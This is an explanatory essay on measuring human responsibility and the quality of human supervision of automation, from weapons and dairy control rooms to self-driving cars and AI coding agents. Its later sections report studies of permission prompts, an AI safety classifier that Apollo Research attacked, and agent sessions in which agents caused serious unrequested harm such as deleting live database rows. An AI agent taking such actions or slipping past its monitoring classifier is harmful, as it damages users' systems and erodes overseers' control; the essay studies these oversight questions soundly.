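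The basic measure also ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose a porch can hold 50 kilograms, and one person dumps 900 kilograms of rubbish on it while another dumps 100. Either load alone would have broken it, so each person scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the acts, which would give these two people 0.9 and 0.1. Someone still has to choose the weights, and it is much less obvious how to weigh a programmer's error against an operator's inattention.

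### What a model leaves out

Some researchers use a stricter definition, under which people are responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of a man who braked at a yellow light and broke his neck when a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the crash by braking, but the injured man could have prevented it by driving on.

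That result seems unfair, partly because the lorry driver could have left a longer gap a minute earlier. A model that begins when the light turns yellow leaves out that choice. Likewise, a model of an industrial accident that begins when the alarm sounds leaves out the decision to have one person watch forty machines.

The stricter definition can also leave nobody responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* describes two factories that could each dump 20 kilograms of a pollutant into a river. Suppose 20 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, and the factories decide at the same time. Neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other might dump its waste, so neither is responsible, even if only one of them dumps. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this by giving a factory that dumps alone a score of 1, and each factory a score of 1/2 if both dump.

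Similar problems arise when robots move among people. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far one party's movement reduces the moves open to another. Suppose a pedestrian could make ten moves if a delivery robot and a cyclist both stayed still, but the robot and the cyclist each block the same two. Stopping only one of them would free neither move, so each scores 0 individually. Together they reduce the pedestrian's options from ten to eight, so as a group they score 0.2. The paper adds a procedure that finds such groups and ranks their members by influence.

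Their scores depend on what they expect each party to do. In their simulations, they expect everyone to stay still, so anyone who walks can count as restricting others. If people instead expected pedestrians to keep walking and robots to wait, the same movements could produce different scores. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with the further problem that chance often affects the outcome.

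### What the person knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

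The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge goes into the calculation. If a drug's side effect kills a patient and the doctor had never heard of it, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor knew. If the side effect is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it, and a calculation that assumes this knowledge may give a degree of blame close to 1. The formula works with either assumption, but it can't be used to determine which is right.

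The share of harm attributed to a person also changes once the harm has happened. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If a cold costs $300, spraying costs each neighbour $30 on average. Once a neighbour has a cold, the chance that they would not have caught it without the spray is one in three, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and his share of the damage is $100. The same reasoning could apply to hospital software that raises the rate of missed fractures from 2% to 3%, provided it causes new misses and prevents none. Nobody may ever find out which of the missed fractures the doctors would have caught without the software.

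Even this version of blame is narrower than moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they think judging his decision morally would also require considering what else he could have done.

### Uncertainty and the human share

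Douer and Meyer consider 1/(N+1) poorly suited to designing automation, because it applies to a known set of acts that led to a known outcome. A designer needs to know how much an operator will usually contribute across many future situations. Their ResQu model estimates this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the amount of uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer can remove. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. For anything in between, the formula is

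H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible result. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing after learning another. If a friend always carries an umbrella when it rains and never otherwise, then learning that it is raining leaves no uncertainty about the umbrella.

Douer and Meyer apply this to Z, the action that the human and machine finally carry out:

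human share = H(Z | the machine's part) / H(Z)

The machine's part includes the measurements it took, its analysis of them and the action it selected. The human share is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the machine's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty about Z. This share is 0 if the machine's part completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the machine.

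Take a machine that answers yes or no equally often, and a person who reverses some of its answers at random, at the same rate for both. The final answers are also half yes and half no, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the person reverses 3% of the answers, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19

so the human share is about 0.19. The table gives other rates, and also the percentage of final answers that would be correct if the machine alone were right 95% of the time.

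| Answers the person reverses | Human share | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95% |
| 3% | 0.19 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 86% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 5% |

The person changed only 3% of the cases, so a share of 0.19 is not the fraction of cases they decided. The share measures the person's influence on the outcome, not the quality of their judgement. It reaches its maximum when the person changes 50% of the cases, even though this makes a good machine useless. The person could do as well by ignoring the machine and tossing a coin.

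The bottom row shows that the measure records only one kind of influence. Someone who reverses every answer the machine gives changes every outcome but gets a share of 0, because anyone who knows the machine's answer can work out the final one. A supervisor who checks every answer and rightly agrees with all of them also scores 0, and so does someone who approves every command from an AI agent without reading it.

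### A weapon with a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or a non-target. An operator sees the classification, has some independent information, and then decides whether to attack. The human share depends mostly on how well the operator and the weapon can each tell targets from non-targets, an ability engineers call sensitivity. With a neutral threshold, a sensitivity of 1 means correctly classifying 69% of targets and 69% of non-targets, and a sensitivity of 2.3 means correctly classifying 87% of each.

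A rational operator's share is below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to 0% if it is more than three times as sensitive. The share is close to 100% if the machine is less than a third as sensitive. If the two are equally good, the share is about 40–60%, because each adds useful information. If they are equally poor, it is 60–80%, because the machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

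The human share also depends on whether the operator and the designers agree about which mistakes are worse. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but its designers set it to attack doubtful targets, and the operator cares much more about sparing civilians. The operator has good reason to rely on it less. When their thresholds for attacking differ by more than a factor of ten, the human share rises from under 10% to 40–50%.

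Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a very different result for a single attack. If the operator approves a strike that kills a farmer, and could have stopped it by refusing, the operator scores 1. The same operator's ResQu share may be almost 0 if they nearly always follow the machine's classifications, because someone who knew only those classifications could predict almost all of the operator's decisions. An investigator who reports only one of these numbers could make the operator look either entirely responsible or almost irrelevant.

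Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. They propose their measure as a way to estimate how meaningful human control is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. That premise is reasonable, but a high share of responsibility cannot be enough to make control meaningful, since a person who decides by tossing a coin also has a high share.

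### What the model assumes

To calculate a share, an analyst has to know the probabilities involved and assume they stay the same over time. The weapon example also assumes the operator knows how good the machine is, uses its information perfectly and bases decisions on independent evidence.

The assumption of stability doesn't hold for a lift that learns from its passengers or an operator who is getting tired. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the human's share at different times to see whether it settles, or using only periods when the system was stable. This may work for a machine that learns for a month and then changes little. It is less helpful for an AI agent whose tools, instructions and underlying model change every few weeks, because there may be too few decisions under any one set of conditions.

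The model also leaves out time, so it can give the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only cancel it. If the machine allows two seconds and the operator takes three, the attack goes ahead only in the second case, and somebody may die.

### Testing the model on students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 90 students in two experiments. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial they saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed a machine's classification.

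The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Each student completed 100 trials with each of two machines, and the researchers calculated the human share from the students' choices. In the last condition below, the machine had a much lower threshold for raising an alarm, so it flagged almost every defective item but also 65% of the intact ones.

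| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Machine's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Suits the student | 69% | 77% |
| 2.3 | 1 | Suits the student | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | Suits the student | 47% | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Suits the student | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Suits the student (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Much lower | 73% | 85% |

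The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, so the model got the order and relative spacing of the conditions nearly right, but some predictions were still far off. When students with poor information used a good machine, their measured share was more than three times the prediction, and this happened again in the second experiment.

These students kept a larger share of the decision than expected, and it made the results worse. The machine alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, but the students and the machine together reached only 2.0, so the students would have done better by following the machine. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

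The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. Their ratings rose and fell with their measured shares, although the students seemed to base these ratings mostly on how good they thought the machine was. They learned after every trial whether they had been right, and 40% of the items were defective. This gave them more chance to find out when to trust the machine than many real operators have, and far more than someone who sees one real fault a month.

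### The dairy operator

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and indicates that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

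An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. If an operator believes that a container still holds milk despite an alert, there is still a 99.775% chance that it is empty. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels and a wrongly flushed container costs 5,040, so complying with the alert costs about 11 shekels on average and inspecting about 748. The best policy is therefore always to comply, which makes the operator's share of the outcome 0.

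The researchers then described an accident to five people at the factory. During a busy shift, an operator complied with a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they asked thought the action was mostly right. The shift supervisor thought it was wrong and held the operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed with the supervisor. Five people are too few to show how common these views are, but the case shows that a person can be fully blamed for an outcome even when their causal share is 0.

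The managers may have been reasonable. In the scenario, the supervisor had filled the container about half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours. At the costs given, an inspection is worthwhile if the chance of a false alert is above about 13%, and someone who knew when the container had been filled might well have put the chance higher. The supervisor knew but was out of the room, and the managers thought the operator should have called to ask.

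Whether the operator deserves blame therefore depends on whether it was reasonable to expect that call during a busy shift, which the share of 0 can't show. The factory could also have shown the time of the last filling next to each alert. The control room's designers may be responsible for leaving it out, but the model divides causal responsibility only between the operator and the automation.

### Judging a single decision

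In 2011 the bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use the case to ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a correct warning. They can't answer this with an average over many decisions, so they add two measures for a single decision.

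The first of these measures shows how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares the best estimate based on all the evidence with the estimates based on the machine's evidence alone and on the human's evidence alone. The second assesses how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the human knew at the time.

In one numerical example, a machine classifies something as a genuine signal. The probability of a signal is 72% based on the machine's classification alone and 1% based on the human's own observation alone. Together they give 8%, much closer to the human's estimate, so the human share of the information is 79%. With the example's payoffs, accepting the signal has an expected value of −8.4 and rejecting it has one of 7.6. The human rejects it and is wrong, but the decision still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, 1.

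This is a clear improvement for judging blame, because a person can have a large share in a bad outcome and still have decided well. But the reasonableness score depends on the units used for the payoffs, because it compares the exponentials of the expected values. In one close case that Douer and Meyer report, the slightly worse action scores 78%. If an analyst wrote the same payoffs in units a tenth the size, every number would be ten times larger and the score would fall to about 9%, though the decision would be the same.

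Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that earlier measures tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more. They consider systems in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They compare each error with what a person working alone would have done. If a model confidently gives a low mark to an unusual essay that a teacher would have marked correctly, they hold the model responsible, together with whoever designed the mechanism for asking a person for help.

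They still hold the model and the designer responsible if the model did not ask for help, even when the teacher would have made the same mistake, because the model should have asked. If it did ask, they hold the teacher responsible for that mistake, which seems harsh on a teacher who marked the essay as well as anyone could have. But including the designer corrects an important omission in the dairy case, because whoever decides when a machine asks for help also decides which mistakes the operator has a chance to catch.

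## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The dairy operator in the previous section had to spot a rare false alert from a sensor that was almost always right. Many jobs now involve this kind of supervisory control, and experiments can help show whether people can do it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. But automation also removes the daily practice that prepares people for both tasks.

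Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new target with a few small adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting it in both directions. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. People who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

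Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check those decisions as the computer makes them. Matthias later used a similar point to argue that supervision cannot restore control over learning machines.

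Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and examples from industry, including a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The paper did not test its argument as a whole, but the argument suggests that people will miss more faults in a machine they have learned to rely on, and that they will cope worse with a breakdown if the machine had been doing more of the job. It is harder to test whether skills fade over years, because most experiments last no more than a few hours.

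### Automation complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the first prediction with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. The participants kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions that the system detected stayed the same throughout four 30-minute sessions for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

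After about 20 minutes, the participants with the steady system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. The researchers called this the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance.

However, when participants had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The poor results therefore probably came from how people divided their attention, not from an inability to watch. Dividing it this way is partly reasonable, because if the fuel needs adjusting every minute and the automatic system rarely misses a fault, people should look mostly at the fuel. An employer who gives an operator several jobs therefore helps decide how closely the operator will watch the machine.

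No session of the watching task lasted longer than half an hour, while real operators may watch for eight hours. The good results on this task therefore don't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

### More automation and worse recovery

The second prediction is based on a proposed trade-off in which more automation improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The finding rests on a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped carry out.

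The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or took on later functions, such as deciding and acting. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. Tau is +1 if results always improve with more automation, −1 if they always get worse and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

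| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what is happening | 11 | −0.29 |

In five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, more automation made performance worse, as Bainbridge predicted.

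The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments that compared a machine that only informs people with one that also chooses what to do. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so it is weak evidence that the boundary lies exactly there. A plausible explanation is that people who have to choose each action keep thinking about the situation and are better prepared when the machine stops.

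Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts, so researchers should study real settings and derive principles from what they find. Wickens and colleagues reply that a study in which Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of the degree of automation was not a proper test. The dispute matters especially for control rooms because most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

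Researchers in this field also rarely repeat each other's experiments. According to *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025), about 9% of the studies it examined from a leading journal explicitly aimed to replicate earlier work, and about three-quarters of those replications shared at least one author with the original.

### Taking over from a car

A Level 3 car makes Bainbridge's problem urgent, because a driver who has been watching a film may have to take the wheel within seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes, almost all in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from the car's take-over request, or the start of a critical event, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

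These studies produced 520 average times, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026).

The longest times come from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry, and the results don't show that they needed 20 seconds. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

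Averages are also a poor guide to safety. Suppose 90 drivers out of 100 take over in 2 seconds and the other 10 need 9 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, but if the car gives 7 seconds' warning, one driver in ten will be too late. Real takeover times are skewed in the same way, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, acknowledge this problem in their own analysis, since collisions are outliers among takeover times. A quick takeover can also be unsafe, for example if a driver grabs the wheel within one second but steers into the next lane. Martens and Zhang note that their analysis measured how long drivers took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards.

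Earlier reviewers cited by Zhang and colleagues concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds' warning to take over, and that 10 seconds seems adequate. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car would have to recognise a problem nearly 200 metres ahead to give 7 seconds' warning. It may be able to give that much warning of roadworks marked on a map, but not of a sensor that suddenly fails or a child who runs out from behind a van.

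It is unclear how well the simulator results apply to real roads. Liang and colleagues cite data on 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average from the simulator studies. The evidence on Level 2 cars, whose drivers must watch the road throughout, is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, and that studies also disagreed about whether it changes the mental effort of driving.

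### The feeling of control

Automation may also weaken an operator's sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own actions. Psychologists can measure this indirectly, because people tend to judge the delay between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. Berberian and colleagues used this illusion in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), where people supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. The illusion weakened as the autopilot did more, and its strength was related to how much control people said they had.

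An operator who feels like a bystander may be slower to step in, and may sincerely deny having caused an accident. But people's sense of control only loosely matches the control they have. A passenger who presses a disconnected "close doors" button in a lift may feel in control when the doors close, and a bored operator with a working emergency stop may feel like a bystander.

### Checking an AI agent's work

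People who supervise AI agents can also feel confident when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

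In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty version ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far they got each time:

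| Step | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

They fixed the other two without a targeted check. Participants made an extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain most of the failures. They often reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases they produced evidence of the fault but didn't see what it meant.

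When participants failed to fix a hidden fault, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a manager would learn very little by asking programmers whether they are sure. The time spent on a task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

Programming knowledge also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. AI agents let people produce code they could not have written themselves, but those people are also the least able to check it.

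### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether this keeps the user in control. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve actions such as running a command. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

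Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

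The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
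| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company ran a command only when both the check and the person allowed it, the two would block 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone blocks 89.0%, so adding the person raises the rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, whereas adding the check to the person raises it by 76 points.

The person would add more if people's mistakes were unrelated to the check's. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If they had also blocked 15% of the commands it missed, they would have stopped about 17 of them instead of 6. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked more harmless to people.

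Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the check blocked the same share throughout. This looks like complacency, since approving had been right dozens of times in a row. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless Anthropic randomized when the command appeared, the testers who got through 50 requests before seeing it may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

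The testers had less to lose than most users because the code was not theirs, and someone protecting their own company's database might read more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, make a similar criticism of the whole field, in which most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Still, the gap is so wide that even a large error would not close it. If people guarding their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they would catch 41% of them, less than half the check's rate. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in real use, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

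A more serious limitation is that Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. The experiment also measured only how often the check blocks dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless, so a fair comparison needs the rate at which a check blocks harmless commands too.

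The results are still evidence against treating a permission request as proof of human control. All 1,053 testers could have stopped the command by refusing it, but 910 approved it without foreseeing what it would do. A user who switches to the automatic check gets better protection in this test, but gives more control to the company that decides what the check should block.

### What improves supervision

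Leaving people a real part in the action helps. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. People responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control over firing the weapon than when the whole process was automatic. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports the same design where recovering from a breakdown is important. Anthropic's testers also had the final decision, but they only had to approve or reject a command the agent had already chosen, and people can approve a command without thinking much more easily than they can choose one.

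Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over sooner when the car alerts them with sound or vibration than when it gives only a visual signal or no signal. They are slower when they are holding a device or doing something else that needs their eyes, so a carmaker could show films on the dashboard and have the car switch them off when the driver must take over.

Drivers who had already done one takeover in the experiment were faster the next time. This supports Bainbridge's advice that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because a very reliable machine gives people almost no practice.

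Reminding people that the machine can fail has a weaker and perhaps shorter effect. In the flight simulator, people noticed more failures when the system's reliability kept changing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the machine if a company staged failures to keep them alert.

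Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults before this and 51% afterwards. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the fault more often. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Employers could still tell staff which faults they missed and show them a test that would have found each one.

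Machines can also adjust how much they do according to the situation or the operator's state. In *Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson combined studies of such adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduces workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Liang and colleagues propose a similar system for cars, which would time its requests to take over by predicting how long the particular driver needs and adding a margin. They warn that if the margin is too long, drivers may mistake the request for a false alarm. Their proposal still needs testing.

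A machine can also do the routine checking, leaving people to make the decisions that matter most. Developers can improve such a check directly. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

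This could make the person's job more manageable. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews them all will approve hundreds of harmless commands between dangerous ones. If the check sends the reviewer only the 20 most suspicious commands, including the dangerous one, the reviewer has a good reason to read each one. But Anthropic's testers saw every request, so their results don't show how well people would do with a short list, and a reviewer can't catch a dangerous command that the check leaves out.

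## How much control users hand over to deployed systems

Experiments can show how well people supervise a machine under set conditions, but not how closely they choose to supervise one in their own work. The records that companies keep on this from running AI agents and robotaxis cover far more people than any laboratory study, but those people chose their own tasks and settings, and the companies choose which figures to publish.

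### What users approve

Anthropic published three sets of usage figures in 2026, mostly about Claude Code. Manual approval was still the default when the first set appeared in February. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' features by outside researchers, describes the same default and a setting that turns it off. It records which controls exist, but not how often people use them.

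Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.

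These figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who tried the product and gave up appear only in the beginners' figures, so part of the rise may come from enthusiasts staying on rather than individuals becoming more trusting. Anthropic adds that some people may have changed the default to suit their preferences as they got to know the product.

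Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. A user who returns only after such a turn ends can inspect the result but can no longer stop the steps that produced it.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's researchers found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 actions. The percentages don't show how many of those a person had approved, or how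 many took place in tests with no real consequences.

People were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% of actions in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Who makes the decisions

An approval rate doesn't show who thought of the action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Decisions about what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished counted as planning, while decisions about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run counted as execution.

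On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a lawyer might ask for a program that finds missing clauses in a folder of contracts and leave Claude to choose the programming language. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

Experts delegated more than beginners. One instruction from a user whom Claude rated as a novice led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert at specifying how a program should reconcile accounts. About 15% of novices' sessions ended in success verifiable from the record, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

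This suggests that people can hand over more work without neglecting it. But Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to check and whether they corrected it. People who supervised well were therefore more likely to count as experts, so the link between expertise and success may partly reflect good supervision.

The count also weights every decision equally. If a user makes nine planning decisions and lets Claude choose one command, the user is counted as making 90% of the decisions, even if that command deletes the customer database.

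### The automatic check becomes the default

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In late October it began extending this default to most Claude apps on the same plans. Users can still switch back to manual approval, but if they never open the settings, the AI classifier approves each action instead of them.

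How much control auto mode takes from a user depends on what they did before. A programmer who used to read every command hands over a real check, while one who skipped all the checks gains some protection. Auto mode also ignores any user-written rule broad enough to allow almost any command. On some matters the classifier can overrule the user. For example, it is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the user's environment, so anyone who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

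Besides the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic supported the change with records of harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

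These rates cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, and the way it selects them could produce the gap on its own. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each cause serious harm. If the system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% (24/381) and 2.4% (24/1,000), even though the two modes are equally safe. People may also have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, since auto mode was optional at the time.

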